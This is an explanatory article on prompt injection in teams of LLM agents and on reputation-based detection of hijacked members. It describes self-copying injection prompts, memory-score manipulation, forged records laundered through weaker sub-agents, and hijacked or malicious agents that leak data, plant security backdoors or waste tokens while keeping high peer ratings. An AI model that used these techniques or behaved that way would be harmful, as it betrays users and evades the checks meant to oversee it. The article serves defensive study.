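# Prompt injection in teams of LLM agents, and detecting hijacked members by reputation

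## Teams of LLM agents, prompt injection and reputation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, one short piece at a time. Developers build agents by giving LLMs tools and a task, and they combine agents into teams to divide up larger jobs. These teams read outside material such as web pages, files and messages. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in that material to make a member of the team work for the outsider instead of the user. One proposed defence uses reputation scores, an old idea from online marketplaces. Members rate each other's work, the system keeps a score for each member, and the team relies less on a member whose score has dropped.

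### Agents and teams

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, with its own instructions and context and usually some tools. The context is all the text the model can read at a given step. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a command line. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

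Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write that loop as three equations. At step t, the agent picks an action based on its history, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns a result, oₜ = E(aₜ). The software adds both to the history, hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ). If the action was to open a web page, the page's text joins the history and can affect every later action.

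A team is several agents, called members, that exchange messages to produce one result. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them as having at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared stored state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The members can all run on one model, but asking one model the same question ten times and keeping the most common answer does not make a team.

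Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the manual for its coding tool, describes a working but still experimental system in which one session leads a team. The lead starts the teammates, assigns tasks and combines the results. Each teammate has its own context and sees only the lead's brief and the project's standing files, not the lead's earlier conversation. To send a message, the software writes an entry into the recipient's mailbox, a file on disk, and then delivers it. It also tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user, so that no teammate can grant permission in the user's name. Members therefore know about each other mostly from what each chose to write down, and any scheme in which they judge each other has to work from that.

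Three arrangements cover most of what follows.

- **Orchestrator with sub-agents.** The orchestrator divides and assigns the work, and a sub-agent is an agent it assigns work to. In Anthropic's research system the lead agent typically starts three to five sub-agents at once. They search the web in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings from which the lead agent compiles the answer.
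- **Chain.** Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, define this as a path. Each member receives the output of the member just before it, and the last output is the team's answer.
- **Debate with a vote.** In the version that Zhao and her co-authors use, members answer in a fixed order. Each sees what earlier members wrote in the current round and everything from previous rounds, and a majority vote over the last round settles the matter.

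Aggregation is the rule that combines members' answers into one. A chain has hardly any, and in a team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator decides how to combine the reports. Debates need an explicit rule, and *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four common ones: equal votes, an LLM judge (a separate model that picks or writes the final answer), votes weighted by confidence, and votes weighted by past performance. The choice of rule can change the outcome. Suppose three members with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 answer A, and two members with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 answer B. A wins by three to two if the votes are equal, but B wins by 1.7 to 1.3 if they are weighted.

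Teams of LLM agents do not always outperform single agents. Kim and colleagues compared the two using the same tools and computing budget, and the teams' results ranged from 81% better on financial analysis that splits into parts to 70% worse on step-by-step planning. Teams amplified errors 17.2 times when members worked separately and nobody checked their output, and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it. These errors occurred without an attacker, so bad contributions are already a problem for teams even when nobody is trying to cause them.

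### A five-member software team

Role-playing software teams date back to early frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), these frameworks used central operating procedures to guide agents in different roles. A small team of this type can serve as a running example.

The team has five members and maintains a shop's website. The planner is the orchestrator. The reader searches the web and summarizes what it finds. The coder writes programs, the tester runs them, and the reporter tells the shop's owner what the team has done. Today's job is to add PDF invoices. The planner asks the reader which software package to use. The reader's summary then goes to the coder, the code to the tester, and the test results to the reporter.

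Only the reader agent opens outside pages. One of these, a forum answer comparing PDF packages, contains text that an outsider planted for agents to find. The outsider wants the team to install a package that the outsider controls.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The US standards agency NIST formally defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. This definition appears in NIST's online glossary and comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

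The attack is direct when a malicious user types the text into the prompt, and indirect when the model reads the text from an outside source, such as the forum page. In an indirect attack, the user can be an innocent victim, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. David C gives another indirect example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter has a model check CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides text in a CV that gets the model to approve it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect injection.

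Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text). The stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, fetched web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning, and tags divide it into roles. The model is supposed to use text tagged as tool output but never obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. They found that the passage's style counted for more than its tag, so models tend to treat text that sounds like a user as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

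Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data such as a surname. Programmers largely eliminated it with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before the surname goes in, so the database can never read the surname as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not carry over to LLMs. Ordinary language lacks a grammar like SQL's, which a parser can use to tell code from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

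*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible as long as a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice, since a model could be vulnerable in principle but very hard to exploit. Still, *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) reports broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

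*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that gives one measure of how often these attacks work. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or roughly 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing their text, which few real attackers can do, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Indirect attacks still work on newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its GPT-5.6 models. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect ones succeeded 3.77% of the time on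 average.

Even a success rate of three or four percent per planted text adds up, because an outsider can plant many texts and a reader opens many pages. If each text has a 3% chance of hijacking the reader and the chances are independent (a simplification), the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A hijacked reader may then spread the planted text in what it writes to the other agents.

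### Reputation systems

A reputation system uses participants' past behavior to estimate how they will behave. It observes what they do, scores it, stores the score, and uses it to choose whom to deal with or how much weight to give them. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea through online commerce, file-sharing networks and earlier software agents. One classic design, Beta Reputation, uses past positive and negative feedback to estimate the chance that the next interaction will be satisfactory. Another, TrueSkill, rates online game players from their wins and losses.

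Each of these steps requires decisions when the members are LLM agents, and the first difficulty is choosing what to observe. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) suggests response times, error rates and safety violations, which a network of agents could use to learn to avoid clumsy or malicious members. Other designs rely on ratings from peers or from an LLM judge. A buyer in an online marketplace knows whether the parcel came, but a coder agent that receives a summary of PDF packages may have no way to judge it except by reading it.

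Tracking a member's reputation across tasks requires identifying it as the same member each time, so Zhang and colleagues have to assume that each agent has a persistent identity. But Claude Code, for example, deletes a team's membership file when the session ends. Anyone who wanted to score its teammates over weeks would have to keep a separate record and decide what counts as the same teammate.

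The system can use the score to weight the members' answers or to decide which members get work at all. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes the first use, in which the system learns a score between 0 and 1 for each agent over successive queries and weights the agents' answers by it when combining them.

### The proposal

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, take the second course, and they name prompt injection as one of their reasons. A team does not know its members' qualities at the outset, they write, and some members may underperform or even "be compromised by malicious prompt injections". In their design members rate each other's solutions, the ratings move each member's reputation up or down, and a core agent, which plays the part of the orchestrator, prefers members with a high reputation and a low cost. As a defence against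 hijacking, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Planted text hijacks a member, and its work gets worse.
2. Its peers notice and give it low ratings.
3. Its reputation score falls.
4. The team stops relying on it.

In the software team, the reader might have a score of 0.8 after some weeks of good summaries, and the planner might use any member that scores above 0.5. If the reader then opens the forum page and its summaries become thin and wrong, the coder and the tester would rate them lower. After several tasks, the reader's score could fall to 0.45, and the planner would give the reading to a substitute.

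Reputation can expose a hijacked agent even when nobody recognises the attack, because raters only have to recognise poor work, whatever caused it. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Experiments so far support the later steps better than the first. Lou and colleagues built all their agents on one model, DeepSeek-R1, and instructed some of them to answer at a "low" level of ability, mostly incorrectly. They used this setting to represent both incapable and malicious agents. Over 30 coding problems, the reputations of the low-ability agents fell and those of the high-ability agents rose, so peer ratings can identify members that do visibly poor work. No agent in the experiment read any injected text. *DART* (2026) comes closer to testing a member that becomes malicious. Its simulation included 19 honest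 agents and three malicious ones that behaved well until round 30, and the system isolated all three without flagging an honest agent. Here too, the experimenters had programmed the misbehaviour in advance.

An outsider has no reason to make the work worse, though, and good reason not to. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent sorting a user's email marked an urgent contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise ordinary summary. The software team's reader could hide an attack in the same way. It could write a clear, accurate comparison of PDF packages that ranks the outsider's package first. The coder would install the package, the invoices would come out correctly and the tests would pass, so the coder and the tester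 would have every reason to give the reader full marks.

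## How planted text takes over one agent and reaches the others

In the software team, only the reader opens the forum page, but the text planted there can also affect the planner, the coder, the tester and the reporter. The text has to enter the reader's context, change what the reader does, and then reach the other members through something the reader writes. Since 2024, models have become much better at ignoring instructions they find in a web page, but they still tend to repeat a false record that another member has summarized for them.

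### Four ways into a team

The simplest attack is direct injection, in which the user puts the planted text in their own message. It matters most for teams that take requests from strangers, such as a shop's customer service desk, since owners have no reason to attack their own systems.

Tool output is a much wider opening because it includes everything an agent fetches. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) lists web pages, emails, PDFs, database entries, images and video transcripts among the possible carriers. The planted text can be invisible to a person, and a planted database entry can have no effect until an agent retrieves it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Until researchers identified it in mid-2025, an email with hidden text could make Copilot leak confidential data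 without the user clicking on anything.

Planted text reaches members that never go online mainly through messages from other members. The coder reads the reader's summary as part of its job, and Cross points out that an agent cannot reliably verify that another agent's output is clean.

The last route is shared memory, the notes that members write during one task and read in later ones. If a hijacked reader saves planted text there, it can resurface weeks later in a session where no member opened the forum page. Replacing the reader would not remove the text, because the new agent would read the same notes.

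### How often takeover succeeds now

Planted text usually fails to take over current frontier models. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% of the time against the related GPT-6 Luna, according to figures Cross takes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October 2026 system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded 0.01% of the time.

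Anthropic's models do about as well. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 tests of agents that operate a web browser. Two months earlier, VentureBeat had reported that 31.5% of attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards. The two browser figures are not strictly comparable, because Opus 5 was tested inside Anthropic's own software, apparently with safeguards on.

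Attack success rates also depend on the agent's task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had worked reached 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸). Repetition helped the attacker much less than this, probably because some scenarios resist every variant.

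Standard tests understate what a determined attacker can do. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares two tests of a Claude Code mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic check. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that one product. It did not tell the model to do anything harmful, and it worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs.

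*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar gap for small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, though the researchers had picked those tasks because they were known weak spots. *FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

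A reader built on a current model will therefore ignore most of the planted text it meets, and most pages contain none. By the time a page hijacks it, the reader will usually have a long record of good summaries and a high reputation score.

### Text that copies itself

An outsider who hijacks the reader agent still needs a way to control the coder agent. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed how planted text could spread through a team by getting each member to copy it into its output. Their text had four parts: a command to ignore the member's own instructions, a task suited to the member's role and tools, a running note of data collected along the way, and a command to reproduce the whole text for the next member.

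Lee and Tiwari describe the effect of infection as a collapse. In a healthy chain, each member performs its own function, so the output for an input x is f₁ ∘ f₂ ∘ … ∘ f_N(x). In an infected chain, every member runs the function in the planted text on the input and the data collected so far.

The tests used chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents had roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. The planted text was meant to produce scams, false content or malware links, or to steal data. Except in data theft, an attack counted as a success only if the last agent produced the harmful output without showing the planted text.

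Lee and Tiwari compared the self-copying prompt with a simpler one that did not copy itself. The simpler prompt told the first agent to pass one instruction to the second, so a third agent would have no instruction to follow. When all members could read the full message history, the self-copying prompt succeeded 13.92% more often than the simpler one with GPT-4o, and 209% more often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, in every type of attack except data theft. In data theft, the simpler prompt did better by 8.48% on average once the chain had more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying the text gave each agent another step to get wrong in an already complicated task.

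The self-copying version did about 20% worse when each member saw only part of the history, because the attack ended if a single member failed to copy the text. For example, if each member had a 90% chance of passing the text on, four handovers in a row would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The simple version rarely got past two agents when members saw only part of the history.

GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was not safer against self-copying attacks. When these attacks failed against GPT-4o, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text (66% of failures, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed by accident, for example because the model did nothing or garbled the copy. Once hijacked, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

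In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari measured how the text spread through a simulated town where agents met in random pairs. They infected one agent by overwriting its instructions. In a town of ten, all the agents were infected after 4.7 turns on average. That is close to the minimum of four turns, since the number infected can at most double each turn if each agent talks to one other. A town of 50 took about 11 turns.

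The spread depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled only three at a time, selected partly by importance, which a language model scored from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line addressed to the scoring model, the average rose to 10 and the infection spread. The same method could also manipulate peer evaluation, because an agent must read an infected summary to rate it.

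Lee and Tiwari propose LLM tagging, which puts a label in front of each message to show that it came from another agent and not from the user. Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Marking, an existing method that inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted the planted text. Tagging and marking together stopped all the attacks. When tagging was combined with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions, 3% of attacks still succeeded. Lee and Tiwari tested only handwritten attacks, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

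Since then, products such as Claude Code have come with labels like theirs built in, and plain commands have come to work less well. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted explicit instructions to AI readers among the files that newer agents were searching. The agents resisted them in every setup where the researchers tried this.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attackers had found self-copying text that still worked on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, the simplest example arrived by email and led the agent to quote the entire message in its reply, so that the reply carried the attack too. Another got an agent to copy the attack into a file. A third used seemingly related Slack messages to draw GPT-5.5 away from the user's task until it forwarded the attack to others. OpenAI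 saw this only in simulated settings and knew of no real incident. It now includes self-copying attacks in the training of new models.

### Forged records and weaker readers

An outsider can also plant a false record that contains no instructions. A member that believes the record is misled rather than hijacked, because it is still trying to do its job. Wang and Mannby tested what happens when a strong orchestrator relies on a cheaper sub-agent to read such material. This arrangement is common because weaker models can cost a tenth as much.

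Wang and Mannby wrote 180 short factual questions about invented events, each with two possible answers. For each question, they put the genuine record in a folder of files and planted a forgery beside it that supported the wrong answer. Most forgeries had the same two flaws. They were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked an accession line, the catalogue entry that every genuine record had. Wang and Mannby counted a harmful error when an agent that could answer correctly without the forgery gave the forger's answer with the forgery present.

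The forgeries came in five forms. The first was a notice that someone had amended the earlier record, and the second was the same notice without the two flaws. The third was a senior archivist's note saying that people had misread the record, and the fourth was a set of later sources that all repeated the false version. The fifth combined the notice, the note and the later sources, which together made up five of the 35 documents.

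Wang and Mannby ran the test in two commercial coding tools and in a 200-line program of their own. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a harmful error. A dash means Wang and Mannby reported no such run.

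| System | Forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Weaker sub-agent reads for orchestrator | Equally strong sub-agent reads for orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Notice | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Notice without flaws | 175/180 | – | 173/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Combined | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
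| Codex | Notice | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Notice without flaws | 180/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex | Combined | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
| Codex | Repeated sources | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Own program | Combined | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Own program | Repeated sources | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

Opus 5 adopted the combined forgery once in 180 runs when it searched the folder itself, and 75 times when Haiku 4.5 searched the folder on its behalf. In Codex, the archivist's note never fooled the orchestrator when the orchestrator read alone, but it succeeded 44 times through the sub-agent.

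Other rows show orchestrators failing even when they read alone. Opus 5 accepted the flawless notice in 175 of 180 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted even the flawed one in 172. Delegation could hardly make those results worse. It added errors mainly on forgeries that the orchestrator would catch and the sub-agent would miss. Wang and Mannby's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 runs by orchestrators reading alone counts only forgeries of this type.

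Two controls suggest that the sub-agent's weakness matters more than delegation itself. Errors stayed near zero when the sub-agent ran on the same model as the orchestrator. Delegating the search of a folder with no forgery in it caused no errors in either product. Wang and Mannby also ran their own program with several pairs of models. Sub-agents weaker than the orchestrator led to harmful errors in 51 to 82% of runs, compared with at most 3% for equally strong ones.

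Their title says that a team is only as safe as its weakest agent, which overstates the result somewhat. With the archivist's note in Claude Code, the team did about as badly as Haiku 4.5 alone (20 errors against 22). With the combined forgery, it made 75 errors against Haiku's 136, so Opus 5 must have caught or avoided many of them. The team also failed on different questions from the ones Haiku failed alone, so testing a sub-agent separately gives a rough idea of how often the team will go wrong but a poor idea of which questions it will get wrong.

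The experiment also forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby removed the orchestrator's file tools, and in Codex they told it not to read the files. In normal use, an orchestrator could check the record itself. The effect also appeared in small tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, but not in a code repository, where one quick search can check a claim. In the three tests where it appeared, orchestrators that did the reading themselves made no errors, while those relying on a sub-agent failed in 40 to 70% of runs.

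### Why a report can convince when its source would not

Wang and Mannby take the term "laundering" from earlier work by Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, in which an attacker's request gained credibility by passing through one agent on its way to the orchestrator. Laundering works partly because summaries leave things out. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance (information about where a record comes from) in all 180 runs. When it relied on reports from Haiku 4.5, the reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 still adopted the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%), compared with 54 of the 84 runs (64%) in which the report left the problem out.

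That pattern did not hold for the archivist's note. Haiku 4.5 mentioned the missing provenance in 55 of 180 reports. The error rate was 13% without the mention and 7% with it, but the difference was not significant. Lost warning signs are therefore probably only one cause.

Another reason may be that the orchestrator checks less when it delegates. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it searched for itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby think that an orchestrator that delegates is still able to check but has no occasion to. They call this a hypothesis because they did not run a version that forced or forbade a check.

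How a false report is delivered also affects whether models adopt it. Wang and Mannby found that models adopted one false report in 85% of runs when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's search, and in 46% when the same text arrived as a message from a peer. Models seem to treat search results as evidence and peer messages as opinion.

In a simulated test on 18 models, those that most often changed a correct answer after seeing a forged document tended to do so least often after a peer's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed a correct answer every time they saw the document and never for the peer's claim. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did so in 8% of cases for the document and 51% for the peer's claim. A strong orchestrator receives a sub-agent's report through the same channel as documents, which it is more likely to accept than a peer's claim.

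Claimed expertise can make a peer more persuasive. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could not see the original source, it abandoned a correct answer in 133 of 180 cases after a peer contradicted it, and in 168 of 180 when the peer was presented as an expert. It never did so when it could see the source, even if the supposed expert cited support.

The reader's summary of PDF packages has most of these advantages. It comes from a search the planner ordered, carried out by the member whose job is to know about such things, and it lacks the odd date or anonymous username that might have made the planner suspicious of the forum post. Wang and Mannby also cite a 2026 study of nearly this situation by Jie Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov. They planted false content on pages that users can write to and got teams of research agents to return and cite it, without injecting any instructions.

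### Passing the error on, and stopping it

Wang and Mannby simulated a chain of three agents to see how far an error spreads. An attacker argued with a worker, and the worker reported its conclusion to a final agent, which wrote the answer without seeing the attack or the source. They tested five models as the final agent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The final answer was never wrong in 780 runs with an honest worker, but it was wrong in 95 to 98% of runs, depending on the model, when the worker was under attack. In the 757 runs where the attacker had fooled the worker, the last agent repeated the error 751 times. The last agent had only the worker's conclusion to work from, so a more capable model in that position could do no better.

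Wang and Mannby then gave the last agent the original source along with the worker's report. The errors fell to zero with all five models, although the attacker still fooled the workers as often as before.

Defences were also tested in a real coding tool, with 40 runs each. Without a defence, 15 runs ended in a harmful error. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1, but the difference between these two results is too small to show which defence works better. When the orchestrator was told to read the record itself, it made no errors.

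Like the last agent in the chain, peer raters that see only the reader's summary can't check it against the sources. They could judge the summary much better if they read the sources too, but a rater that opens the forum page also reads whatever the outsider planted there.

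## Weak, misled, hijacked and malicious members

If the reader agent recommends the wrong PDF package, it may be bad at comparing software, or it may have believed a false post. Planted text may have given it a new goal, or an attacker may have built it. Its summary could look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ.

| Kind of member | Cause of the fault | Whose goal it serves | When the fault begins | What would cure it |
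|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Too little ability for the job | The user's | When it gets work that is too hard | A better model, clearer instructions or easier work |
| Misled | False content that it read and believed | The user's | When it reads the content | A correct source, or a check against other sources |
| Hijacked | Injected text that it obeyed | An outsider's | When it reads the text | Clearing its context and removing the text |
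| Malicious | An attacker built or controls it | The attacker's | Before it joins, though it may behave well at first | Removal |

Hijacking changes a member's goal but not its skill. A hijacked member writes as fluently as before and keeps its old reputation score. It may recover in a new session with the same model and instructions, because that session starts without the planted text, unless the member has copied the text into notes or files that the new session opens. Clearing the context doesn't change a malicious member's goal, which comes from its standing instructions or the model's trained weights.

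The line between misled and hijacked members is harder to draw. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example of each. A hijacked agent summarizing an email obeys a line in it telling the agent to forward all files to an attacker. A misled agent reviewing a scientific paper is too generous because the paper describes itself as the best work in its field. That paper contains no instruction, and the agent is still doing the user's job, only badly. A forum post that orders agents to recommend a package can hijack its readers, while one that falsely reports that most developers use the package can mislead them. Training a model to ignore outsiders' orders helps only against the first kind of post.

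Published studies often use one word for several of these kinds of member. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) uses "malicious" both for agents that are hostile when they join and for honest ones that prompt injection turns later. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies "clumsy or even malicious" agents together. A result about "malicious agents" may therefore reveal little about hijacked ones. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes a "confused deputy", an authorised agent that injected content steers into misusing its authority, from a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

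*GUARDIAN*, by Zhou, Wang and Yang, describes three ways an error can spread among agents writing a biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. In the first, an agent invents a detail about his degree and the others repeat it. In the second, a malicious agent changes the end of a visiting professorship from 2016 to 2015. In the third, no member is at fault. An honest agent writes the correct year, but an attacker alters its message on the way to another agent. The recipient sees the wrong date under the honest agent's name and would lower its rating of that agent.

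### Five hard cases

Suppose a member's score is the share of its last 20 jobs that its peers accepted as good work, and the planner's threshold is still 0.5.

A coder that is merely bad at its job is a weak member. If 12 of its 20 programs fail, its score is 0.4 and the planner replaces it. Reputation works best on weak members because their failures are frequent and the tester can see them. Experiments that use low ability to stand in for malice test only this kind of fault. Peers can still miss a weak member's errors. Huang and colleagues found that, in all six systems they studied, a comment saying the bug had been fixed could get the team to accept code that was still wrong.

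A reader that relays a forged record is misled. If the coder and the tester see only the reader's summary, they accept it and the reader's score stays at 1.0. If they check the source and find the forgery, one bad summary in 20 lowers the score to 0.95. Neither score gives the planner a reason to act, and a replacement running on the same model would probably relay the forgery too.

The wrong member can also lose reputation for a failure. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious agent that recommends a software library that does not exist. The other agents adopt it without checking, and the program fails. In the software team, the reader could make that recommendation, and the coder's score would fall when the program failed.

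A coder that inserts a flaw only in security code is probably hijacked or malicious. Suppose two of its 20 jobs involved passwords or payments, and it left a backdoor both times. All 20 programs do what the owner asked, so a score based on whether the code works is 1.0. If a security reviewer rejects the two bad programs, the score is still 0.9, far above the poor coder's 0.4, even though the poor coder is much less dangerous. A separate score for security work would be 0 out of 2.

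Even that would not show that anyone had attacked the coder, because honest coding agents leave many security flaws in their code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but no agent's code was both working and secure in more than 25.1% of tasks. At least about 66% of each agent's working programs therefore failed the security tests (1 − 25.1/73.6).

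Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so the rate for ordinary shop code is probably lower. But if an honest coder left a flaw in 66% of its security jobs, independently each time, it would fail five in a row about 13% of the time (0.66⁵). Flaws in five out of five jobs would therefore be a good reason to take the coder off security work, but only weak evidence of sabotage. Repairs can also introduce flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 failures in which agents' code passed its checks but was not secure. In 52 of them, the agent had introduced a vulnerability while repairing something else. Ten of those 52 vulnerabilities were passwords or keys written directly into the program.

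A tester that does perfect work while leaking data is also hijacked or malicious, but it scores 1.0 however carefully its peers read its reports, because the harmful action, such as sending the customer list to an outside address, never appears in the work they rate. OWASP (2025), which publishes lists of common software security risks, puts "Agent Goal Hijack" first on its list for agents and gives silent data leaks as the example. When Laws and colleagues had one agent collect the others' stored tasks, it obtained 93% of the relevant ones, while the team's accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% without an attack.

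The record of what the tester did can still contain evidence of a leak. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to search the agent's actions for the harmful one. The program could find it because it was written to look for that action. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that users would find it, because the logs are long and complicated.

A member that wastes the team's token budget but answers correctly could be any of several kinds. Xie and colleagues built a malicious agent that posed as a careful teammate, raising side issues and asking for more checks. In a team of equals running on GPT-4o mini, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 83% with this agent and 85% without it, which is within the margin of error, but the team used 68% more tokens with it. On school maths problems, accuracy went from 96% to 95% and token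 use rose by 52%.

Planted text can have the same effect on an honest member. Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025), in *OverThink*, hid decoy puzzles in material that reasoning models read before answering a question. The models still answered correctly, but their reasoning grew 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of questions. None of the four kinds fits this case well. "Hijacked" is the nearest, because the model spends most of its effort on an outsider's puzzle, though it passes on nothing false and still serves the user. A token count would expose the waste, but an honest member that is wordy or has a hard job can also use many tokens.

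### What the score shows, and when the cause matters

A score for answer quality can expose faults that are frequent and that raters can recognise in the answers. It can therefore identify most weak members, as well as compromised members whose attack is to give bad answers. It misses rare faults, because the member's good answers outweigh them. It also misses false content that the raters believe too, and any harm done outside the answer. Separate scores for sensitive work, checks against sources, token counts and action logs each help detect some of these problems.

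If the recommended package looks wrong, the coder should not install it, whatever the cause. What the team should do next depends on the cause. Replacing a weak reader with a better model solves the problem, but replacing a misled one may not if the false post is still up. A hijacked reader can return to work after a restart, provided the team blocks the page and cleans its shared notes. Restarting a malicious reader would only give it another chance to do harm.

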